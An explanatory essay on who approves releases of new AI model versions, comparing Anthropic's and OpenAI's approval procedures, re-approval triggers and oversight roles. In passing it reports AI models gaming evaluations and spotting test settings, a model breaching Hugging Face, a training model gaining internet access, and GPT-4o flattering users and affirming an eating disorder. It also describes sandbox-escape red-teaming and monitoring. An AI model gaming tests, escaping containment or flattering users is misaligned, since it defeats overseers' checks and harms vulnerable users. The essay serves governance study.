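# Who approves the release of a new AI model version: safety leads, independent auditors and ethics boards

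## What is a release approval, and what do passed tests leave undecided?

A release approval is the permission that a named person or body must give before a new version of an AI model may go into wider use. Companies that build general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, replace them often. Before each replacement, they test the new version for ordinary faults and dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Someone then has to read the results and decide whether to release the new version.

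Up to three parties may share the decision to release a model version. A safety lead is the executive or internal group responsible for judging whether the version is safe enough. An independent auditor, who may be an outsider or an employee with a separate reporting line, checks the company's evidence or procedures. An ethics board is a group meant to promote ethical conduct in the organisation, and its decisions may be binding or only advisory.

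Companies divide these roles differently and may lack some of them altogether. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of twelve developers. All twelve describe some form of internal or external oversight, but only nine contain conditions for halting a deployment. METR also found substantial differences among the policies.

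### One version, from checkpoint to public release

Suppose a developer is training a successor to its current chat model. At intervals, the training software saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint. Engineers pick one, train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and propose it as the candidate for release. Only the research team can use it so far. The company plans to open it first to all staff, then to a few hundred outside customers, then to everyone.

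Each of those moves to a stage with wider use is a promotion. Before each promotion, the version must pass a gate, which is a set of conditions, usually test results and safeguards. The first promotion is already a kind of deployment, called internal deployment, because employees and the company's own automated systems begin to rely on the model before any customer sees it. The last promotion may take several forms. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, civil society groups and academics, distinguishes a hosted service, where the developer keeps control of the model, from an open release, where anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

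The imaginary company sets two conditions for public release. The candidate must score below 60% on a set of problems about planning dangerous laboratory work, and a filter must block at least 95 of 100 attempts to get weapons advice out of it. The candidate scores 52% and the filter blocks 97 attempts, so both conditions are met. Staff can establish this by comparing the results with the thresholds, but three attempts got through, and somebody has to judge whether that is acceptable.

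Risk specialists also separate testing from the decision to release. The *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, distinguishes "measure" (testing and tracking risks) from "manage", where an organisation determines whether development or deployment should proceed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk evaluation, which compares the estimate with criteria set beforehand and ends in a decision. It treats the acceptability of the risk and the deployment decision as two topics within evaluation, which is useful because a company can find a risk tolerable and still have good reasons not to release.

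### Why a pass does not settle the matter

A low score on a test of dangerous ability is weaker evidence than a high one, because the model may have an ability that the testers did not find. They may have prompted it badly or given it too little time. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also found that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before deployment. The candidate's score of 52% might therefore understate its ability.

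Someone chose the 60% threshold before the candidate existed, because a limit set in advance is harder to bend when a launch date is near. But such a limit reflects what the people who set it were worried about at the time. According to METR, the threats that policies most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only some policies deal with large-scale persuasion or with models that deceive their own developers. A version can meet every condition at a gate and still be dangerous in a way that no condition mentions. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. NIST suggests documenting the risks that an organisation cannot or will not measure,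 which would at least let whoever approves the release see the gaps.

For safeguards, the difficulty is scale. The filter's 97 out of 100 comes from a limited number of attempts by people the company recruited. After release, strangers will make many more attempts and tell one another what works. If a thousand people a day tried and the test rate held, thirty would succeed daily, but the rate may not hold. NIST wants developers to demonstrate performance under conditions similar to deployment and to record how far the results generalise. This is sensible advice, but it is hard to follow for a product that millions of people will use in different ways.

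Residual risk is the risk that remains after the company has accounted for its safeguards. NIST defines it as the sum of all unmitigated risks, and lists four possible responses to a serious risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. Accepting a risk is a decision a person makes, and even a very good test result can't replace that decision. A test can at most show how large a risk is, and how much risk is worth running depends on what the release is for and who would be hurt.

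Sometimes a model does not clearly pass its tests. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out, from their pre-deployment tests, that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released those models with additional safeguards. That may have been the right decision, but they made it without clear evidence for or against release.

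Stopping every version that fails a gate, and having people review those that pass, is probably more workable than letting test thresholds alone decide. A purely mechanical rule would miss whatever the tests miss. Discretion also carries a risk, because a manager who is free to hold back a version that passed may also be free to promote one that failed. This is a reason to bind the company to its thresholds. A decision to promote a version despite a refusal or an adverse recommendation is an override, and a rule that doesn't cover overrides leaves it unclear how much weight a refusal carries.

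### Six powers over a release

To say that somebody is "involved" in a release decision conveys very little. Six different powers can hide behind the word.

The weakest role is to *be notified*, which means learning of a decision or event without having a say in it. For instance, Partnership on AI advises developers to notify partners of significant incidents after release. People who are *consulted* give their view before the decision, but the decision-maker may ignore it. NIST recommends that organisations consult domain experts, users and affected communities to support risk assessments, as necessary given the organisation's tolerance for risk.

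To *recommend* is to propose a definite answer that someone else may reject. Under Microsoft's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), executives receive the test documentation and a recommendation. The recommendation must include the case that safeguards have brought the model down to low or medium risk, that its marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk, and that the company can deploy it securely. The executives or their delegates then make the final decision. The recommendation may carry great weight, since the people who write it know the evidence best, but the decision-makers can still release a version against it.

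The power to approve often includes the power to refuse. The US government's procedure for its own computer systems gives both to one person. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), a senior official must decide whether the security and privacy risk of operating a system is acceptable, using a package that includes assessment reports and a plan for fixing remaining problems. The official then approves or denies the authorization. CSF Tools' *CA-6*, an online copy of the matching security control, describes authorization as a management decision in which senior officials "explicitly accept the risk".

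The power to approve a release and the power to refuse one have different effects when a committee does nothing. If the rules require the committee's approval, its failure to meet holds up the release. If the committee has only a right to refuse, the version goes out unless its members learn of the plan in time, read the evidence and act. A right to refuse therefore depends heavily on a right to be notified early.

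To *reverse* a release is to withdraw a version already in use. NIST calls for assigning responsibility to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use. The developer of a hosted model can do this by switching back to the old version. Partnership on AI points out that once a model's weights are public, the original developer in effect cannot decommission the systems that others build with them. The decision before an open release therefore matters more, because mistakes are harder to correct afterward.

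### Three roles, three questions

The safety lead, the auditor and the ethics board each have a different question to settle, so it helps to treat them separately.

The safety lead has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Three in a hundred weapons requests got past the filter, so the safety lead asks how bad the advice was and whether a second filter or a slower rollout would help. The auditor has to judge whether the evidence is sound. This includes checking whether the testers examined the version the company will ship or an earlier checkpoint, and whether they ran the filter test once or ran it five times and reported the best result. An auditor can answer these questions without an opinion on how much risk is tolerable.

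The ethics board asks whether the company should offer the product at all. If the company wants to sell the candidate as a companion for lonely teenagers, the board may still think the product is wrong even when the model passes its tests and the evidence is in order. *Manage*, a set of suggestions that accompanies NIST's AI framework, allows for this conclusion. It notes that an AI system may not be the right solution to a given problem and recommends formally weighing the system's negative risks against its benefits. Partnership on AI also includes ethics review among its baseline practices, with guidelines on when a developer should not release a model.

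A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. Excellent evidence may show that the risk is intolerable, and a project may be worthwhile even though its tests were sloppy. If one person answers all three questions, the company may never notice that one was skipped.

### Separation of duties and the Three Lines Model

The idea of splitting a decision among several people is much older than AI. Accountants and security engineers call it separation of duties. NIST's glossary entry *SoD* defines it as the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone, and gives the example that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. According to the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a state government standard, the practice reduces errors and means that anyone who wants to commit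 fraud must find an accomplice.

Under this principle, the team that built a candidate model, and may have announced its launch date, should not both write the test report and sign the release. The argument that separating these tasks guards against fraud applies well to AI models. The argument that it catches errors depends on the second person really checking the work, and whether extra approvals catch more mistakes is an empirical question.

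The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for people who audit their own organisations, has a fuller scheme. Its Three Lines Model sorts work into three kinds. First-line staff provide the product and manage its risks. Second-line staff contribute expertise on risk, and monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board, the organisation's highest governing body, independent assurance that the rest is working. All three lines work at the same time, despite the numbering.

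*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how the three lines of defense model would apply to an AI company. Research leads, product managers and the executives above them form the first line. Risk management, legal and compliance teams form the second. Internal audit is the third, and an ethics board could share its duties if the board is organisationally independent of management. Schuett found no sign at the time that big technology companies or AI research labs had adopted the model. He repeated a common complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", and found no high-quality study showing that the model reduces risk in any industry.

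The IIA's *Statements of Position* now include a version of the Three Lines Model published on July 8, 2026, which replaces the earlier paper. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the new version keeps the core structure. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the risk expert Norman Marks objects that the new definition of the second line is so broad that senior managers and production supervisors would arguably fit it. He also doubts that the model changes any decision a board makes.

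The IIA says second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whomever they report to, because their advice contributes to management's decisions. A safety lead who can refuse a release makes one of those decisions rather than only advising on it. Schuett counts a legal team as second line only while it has no power to decide. By that test, a safety lead with a veto is no longer second line and is part of the management that the auditors are supposed to check.

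According to the IIA, internal auditors protect their independence by making no management decisions and by declining to give assurance on activities for which they were recently responsible. Mims reports that the 2026 version also gives them no decision-making authority. An internal auditor who signs a model's release has helped make the decision and can no longer give the board an independent view of it. The auditor can avoid this by attesting only that the evidence is sound, while a rule or an executive makes the release conditional on that statement.

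## Which changes to a model need a fresh approval?

A release approval covers one version of a model, with particular uses and safeguards, but developers keep changing all three afterwards. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on November 17, 2026. Six days later, it began offering ChatGPT users a variant of Sol meant for everyday conversation, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

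If new models need approval, someone has to decide whether a variant counts as a new model. The name is little help, because the company chooses it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year in ChatGPT, all under the same name. Each involved new post-training, the later training that shapes how a base model answers.

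Sending every change through a full review would be a mistake too. Some updates fix safety faults, and waiting for the committee would keep the faulty version in use longer. People who sign dozens of trivial changes a month will probably stop reading them. A company therefore needs a re-approval trigger, a written description of the changes or events that void the old approval.

### OpenAI's three stages

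OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. At each stage, the company evaluates the model and its safeguards, and asks whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and access.

In the research stage, OpenAI knows least about how the model will behave, so it relies on containment. It trains frontier models, its most capable, in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and virtual machines without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape the system or contact agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing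 any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Developers would then need approval to continue within a stage as well as to leave it.

Once a model is deployed internally, employees can give it access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code and internal infrastructure, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported. At this point OpenAI depends more on alignment (the model's tendency to act as its developers intend) and on real-time monitoring. The main worries are that a model will get around security restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. OpenAI also evaluates whether monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions, which is easier when a model writes out its intention to cheat.

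Before an external deployment under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, staff compile the results of capability tests into a Capabilities Report. If the model reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds, they add a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. Staff send their reports to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders that recommends whether to deploy.

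These reviews apply even to updates that change the version number only slightly. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the following release, has its own preparedness assessment and a section on internal deployment. It is less clear who approves each step. The November post says only that the SAG "may" review the company's determinations, under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The stages also suit newly trained models better than other changes. A retrained model starts again in research and goes through the reviews as it moves towards release, whereas a new instruction to a model already in public use may not trigger any of them.

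### What the written triggers cover

The main trigger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous-capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only staff use it. A significant change in an existing model's conditions of use, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding significant features, also counts if it makes the old reports no longer reasonably applicable.

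That is much broader than "new models", but it leaves a gap for small updates, which the framework covers only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Staff can't know that an increase is unexpectedly large until they have measured it, so in practice somebody has to suspect such an increase before the framework applies to a small update. Under a footnote, a model fine-tuned, compressed or distilled (trained to imitate a larger model) from one below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly.

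OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European rules, partly fills the gap. It allows but does not require OpenAI to run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. The results help OpenAI decide whether the model needs more safeguards or a revised Model Report, which records the model's risk assessment.

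Every six months, OpenAI also determines whether the Model Reports for its most capable models need an update. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice. The second exception saves paperwork, but the older model may stay in use long after the new one is released.

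Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issues a Risk Report every three to six months instead of one for each release. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with wide access, and the automation of research. Comparing new models with those already analysed is sensible because several small unanalysed steps add up to a significant one.

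For a model that only staff use, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that the model could pose sabotage or automated-research risks significantly greater than those it has analysed before. If staff begin using a model on March 1 and the company makes that determination on March 20, the analysis is due on April 19, seven weeks after first use. The next Risk Report must also discuss whether decisions to deploy such models internally still appear reasonable. This review is useful, but it happens after the models have been deployed.

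None of this requires Anthropic's staff to hold a version until the analysis is published. A separate part of the policy gives the power to approve to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. The RSO approves "relevant" deployment decisions and also interprets the policy, and so has a large say in which releases need approval. OpenAI gives a similar role to the SAG, which has the final say when it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model.

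At both Anthropic and OpenAI, insiders judge whether a trigger applies. Anthropic commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, which could reveal a missed trigger. OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let four outside organisations assess parts of its safety work from within. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework containing those commitments as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds.

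### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

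In that first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer one published on May 2, it explained that it had tested many small adjustments separately and then merged them into one model. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Each adjustment had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The assembled version of an update therefore needs its own approval, even if each part has been approved separately.

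OpenAI tested the assembled version before launch. Its offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of questions to the model, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Poor results on the safety evaluations could block a launch, but those evaluations mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI used tests for faults such as deception more to track progress than to stop a release. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

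The only warning came from experienced model designers, who talk to each candidate model before launch. Some of them reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh this vague complaint against good test numbers. It launched the model because trial users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

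OpenAI's account doesn't identify who could have stopped the update. It says "we decided" and names no person or committee. OpenAI only consulted the testers, and the SAG probably had no duty to review the update. OpenAI had revised the Preparedness Framework nine days before the rollout, and the new version doesn't cover persuasion. An update that made the model more flattering but not more capable would not have met the test for a covered deployment.

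One more signature might not have helped either, since the signer would have seen the same good results and the same vague complaint. Giving testers the right to delay the launch by a few days, until someone had worked out what felt wrong, might have helped more. OpenAI's announced changes partly move in that direction. It promised to approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch, and to let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a release. It also committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good, and began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process. In some cases, it said it would first try a version on users who opt in.

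OpenAI expected the April update to have a subtle effect, so it did not announce it. It has since concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". Taken literally, this means every launch needs a fresh approval, a much wider rule than the one in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does not say in the post who gives that approval.

### Rollback, suspension and expiry

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, watched how people used the new version over the next two days, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

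A rollback should not normally need a fresh approval, because the company has already approved the version it is returning to. The old version does need to be ready for use and still compatible with the systems around it. The Sunday night fix is a harder case, because it was an unplanned change to a model with hundreds of millions of users. If the rules had required a full review first, the sycophantic version would have stayed in use longer. It seems reasonable to let staff restrict or restore a model at once and have the approver review the change afterward, but to require approval beforehand when a change gives the model more freedom or more users.

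Sometimes an approval stops being valid even though the model hasn't changed. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any workload that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It built a more restricted way to run code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI was in effect re-approving particular uses of its models, which a single decision on each model would not have distinguished.

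A test result had a similar effect in August. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the higher of the framework's two thresholds. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that the company paused all Astra activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI acted on this preliminary finding before it had settled the classification. That is the right order for a suspension, because waiting for certainty would have meant running the model under rules written for a weaker one.

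In September a model in training used a faulty network setting to get limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家 also describes a "control room" that can stop output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. That is not fairly comparable to the 24 hours for GPT-4o, because stopping research is much easier than replacing a public product without breaking it.

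An expiry date would end an approval even if nobody had noticed a problem. The Preparedness Framework offers a good technical argument for one. It treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of a model. An approval therefore becomes less reliable over time, even if the model stays the same. OpenAI's six-monthly check and Anthropic's regular Risk Reports respond to this, but they are only reporting schedules, and neither policy requires a model to be withdrawn when a report is late.

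An approval can also expire under certain conditions. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification may no longer hold. These conditions could be the most useful trigger for a fresh approval if they are specific. For example, staff can watch for someone publishing a reliable way around the weapons filter, but if the condition were only "risks materially increase", they would still have to argue about whether it had been met.

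### Four possible triggers, three sample updates

The imaginary company from the previous section has now released its candidate model, which scored 52% on the dangerous laboratory problems, against a limit of 60%. In one week, staff propose three updates. The first would retrain the model briefly on user ratings, which moves its score to 53%. The second would add a line to the system prompt telling it to be warm and supportive. The third would let it send emails and run code on customers' computers.

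| Trigger | Retrained model | Changed system prompt | New tool permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in capability | Missed | Missed | Caught only if staff test with the tools connected |
| Large amount of training compute | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Any change in behaviour | Caught if a test measures the right behaviour | Caught if a test measures the right behaviour | Caught |
| Expiry date | Caught late | Caught late | Caught late |

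A capability trigger suits the risks that OpenAI and Anthropic worry about most. It would catch a retrained model that had suddenly become good at planning laboratory work, but not one that had merely become more flattering. It also depends on the thresholds a company has set, and METR found such thresholds in only nine of the twelve policies it compared.

Compute, the amount of calculation used in training, is a convenient threshold because staff know it before training starts and can hardly dispute it. A rule might require fresh approval whenever retraining uses more than a tenth of the original compute. This would cover most new generations of models, but it would miss a short round of post-training, which can change a model's manner with very little compute, and changes to prompts and permissions, which involve no training.

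Requiring fresh approval for "any change in behaviour" is the hardest rule to apply, although it sounds like the safest. Taken literally, it would require approval constantly, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Under a practical reading, staff would compare the results of behavioural tests before and after the update, but those tests looked good for GPT-4o.

If approvals expire, every change eventually gets reviewed. But with a six-month limit, an update made the day after an approval could run for almost half a year without review, and the sycophantic GPT-4o caused harm within a few days. Expiry works better as a backup, mainly for models that nobody is updating any more.

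A more workable trigger is any change to the weights, system prompt, tools or safeguards, because the company can confirm such a change from its own records without interpreting a test. The size of the review can then depend on the change. For the new line in the prompt, a short set of behavioural tests and a quick way to switch back may be enough. The retrained model needs the full set of tests again and a few days with the expert testers. The tool permission needs a full review even though the model is the same, because the earlier tests covered what the model would say, and it can now act on a customer's computer.

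Someone still has to classify each update as small or large. The product team is badly placed to do this because it wants to launch, and the classification determines how much scrutiny the update gets. OpenAI's own staff thought the April 2025 update was "fairly subtle".

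## Who decides inside the company, and can the safety lead refuse?

Once staff have classified an update as large, it goes to the people who can approve it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approve together, so the RSO can probably refuse. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate decides, so the SAG can't stop a release.

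### Anthropic's two approvers

Anthropic's written procedure centres on its regular Risk Report. Staff with expertise in each danger assess the risks and draft the report. Anthropic then asks other employees to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.

The drafters may use this criticism to improve the report, but the chief executive and the RSO receive it with the report. Once they approve the report, they must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects a majority of the board. This is a good rule because drafters can't easily hide an inconvenient objection from the people who decide or from those who oversee them, even if they leave it unanswered.

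The chief executive and the RSO make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting deployment or development plans. They need the board and the Trust to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the marginal risk argument, which is that a release adds little danger because other developers' models already pose the same danger.

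Anthropic lists six duties for the RSO: approving releases, proposing changes to the policy, checking major contracts against it, overseeing how the company carries it out (including whether the work has enough resources), handling reports that someone has broken it, and interpreting it when the wording is unclear. Checking contracts may matter more than it seems, because if a sales team has promised a large customer a new model by June, the company will find it much harder to refuse the release in May. So it helps if the RSO sees the contract before anyone signs it.

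Some of these duties conflict. The RSO runs the safety programme, interprets its rules and judges whether its results are good enough to release a model. Someone in that position may be slow to conclude that the programme has failed.

The policy is less detailed about a model released between two Risk Reports. The RSO's general duty to approve relevant deployment decisions covers the release, but the policy requires drafting, criticism and notifying the board only for the Risk Report, not for a single release. Anthropic may well do more than this in practice.

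Anthropic's policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. The most natural reading is that both must approve, so either can block a release, because the policy gives the power to "the CEO and RSO". But it describes the RSO only as "a designated member of staff", and doesn't specify who appoints the RSO, for how long, or who can dismiss them. If the chief executive can replace the RSO, a refusal may hold only until the chief executive appoints someone else.

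The duty to inform the board has a related gap, because it begins "following approval" of a Risk Report and so isn't triggered by a refusal that stops the report. The board might still hear of the dispute informally, and the Trust might hear of it in its regular briefings. Anthropic could close both gaps by stating that a release waits if either approver refuses, and that both approvers then send their reasons to the board.

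The chief executive can't rewrite the policy alone to get around a refusal. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's procedure is in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which the company is rewriting. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, most of the document dates from December 2023, and OpenAI has concluded that the document no longer fits the systems the company is building. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and still linked to the April 2025 version. At the end of that month, OpenAI was working on a framework for the safety documentation it wants before training continues. It does not appear to have published a replacement for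 the 2025 text since.

Under that text, the SAG reviews a model in up to two rounds. In the first, it reads the Capabilities Report and decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If the evidence is insufficient, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators. The SAG also approves the threat models, which describe how a given ability could lead to severe harm. This gives it considerable control over what the testers look for, though it doesn't make the final decision.

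If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG goes on to the Safeguards Report. It weighs the model's abilities, the ways they could cause harm, how well the safeguards work, and the risk that other companies' models already create. It can then reach one of three findings:

- It is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, and recommends deployment.
- It needs further evaluation of how well the safeguards work.
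- It finds the safeguards insufficient, and recommends stronger ones or different conditions for deployment.

The imaginary company's candidate model has a filter that stopped 97 of 100 attempts to get weapons advice. If the company used OpenAI's procedure, its advisory group could accept the filter, ask for 5,000 more test attempts, or recommend a second filter and a release to vetted laboratories only. The list does not include a finding that a model should not be released under any conditions. A group that reached that view could recommend very narrow conditions, but OpenAI also expects the SAG to "strive" for measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. This expectation may make the group's advice easier to accept, and it also nudges the group towards finding some way to release the model.

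The SAG's recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the residual risk, and can reject the recommendation. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the framework, also describes the SAG as giving guidance and leadership as making the final decision. The framework doesn't limit who the delegate may be, so the chief executive could choose the head of the product team that wants the launch.

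The framework requires a model that reaches the "High" threshold to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. Releasing a model after the SAG finds its safeguards insufficient would seem to break this rule, but the chief executive has the final say within management and may judge the safeguards sufficient. The rule therefore prevents such a release only if the chief executive accepts the SAG's finding or the board reverses the chief executive's decision.

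OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the SAG taking part. Under the framework, the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", a term for the US Senate practice of blocking a vote by prolonging debate. A committee that can't agree shouldn't be able to hold up an urgent safety fix, but the framework already has a fast track for risks that develop quickly. The clause also applies to every decision, including a launch that is urgent only because a competitor has just released something.

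OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the SAG needs, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate. Short terms bring in fresh views, but a member who has opposed several launches can stay on only if the leadership they opposed reappoints them.

The SAG also reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. At Anthropic, by contrast, the board must approve changes. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework lists more people who may propose changes to it, including the general counsel and the chief compliance officer. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, but only "for oversight".

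OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. Astra reached that level in 2026. Under the framework's procedure, the chief executive has the final say on both what those standards are and whether Astra meets them.

### Who recommends, who decides and who can refuse

Microsoft and OpenAI both leave the final decision on release to executives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the frameworks published by twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four dimensions, one of which is risk governance.

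The table separates the decisions because the same person may have a veto over one and only a voice in another.

| Decision | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Risk Report and the plans that follow from it | Internal experts, with comments from other staff | Chief executive and RSO | Probably either of them |
| Anthropic: the same, when the marginal risk argument plays a major role | Internal experts, with comments from other staff | Chief executive, RSO, board and Trust | The board or the Trust, and probably the chief executive or the RSO |
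| Anthropic: change to the policy | Chief executive and RSO | Board, after consulting the Trust | Board |
| OpenAI: release of a covered model | SAG | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse |
| OpenAI: whether the framework covers a model, if unclear | No one named | SAG | SAG |
| OpenAI: change to the Preparedness Framework | SAG | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate |
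| Microsoft: release of a model | Staff who submit the test documentation | Executives or their delegates | Executives or their delegates |

The SAG has final authority over only one of these decisions, whether the framework covers a model. This matters because a model outside the framework never gets a Capabilities Report. But this authority only lets the SAG require a review, and the chief executive can still reject the result.

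### Effective challenge

Bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Banks use statistical models to price loans and estimate losses, and a mistake in one can be expensive. In 2011, two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on managing this risk. They made "effective challenge" its guiding principle, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get changes made. They said this depends on incentives, competence and influence.

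Their guidance was about models far simpler than Claude or GPT-6, but the three conditions concern the people doing the checking, so they apply well to these models too. They also require more than a veto for the safety lead. A safety lead with a formal right to refuse may never use it, because refusing is bad for their career or because they don't understand the evidence.

**Incentives.** The bank regulators expected people to have stronger incentives to challenge a model when they are separate from those who build it, and when pay and company culture reward criticism. Anthropic's policy doesn't cover the RSO's pay or require the RSO to be separate from model development, and OpenAI's framework doesn't cover the SAG chair's pay. OpenAI's framework describes the SAG as a cross-functional group of company leaders, so its members presumably have other jobs, some of which may depend on launches.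 If the RSO or the SAG chair owns shares in the company, as senior staff at technology firms usually do, a long delay could cost them money. The amount could be large at OpenAI, where a stock market listing could value the company at up to $1 trillion, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

The SAG chair has the weaker position, because the chief executive or a delegate appoints the chair and makes the decisions that the chair is supposed to challenge. Anthropic may have the same problem, but its policy does not specify who appoints the RSO.

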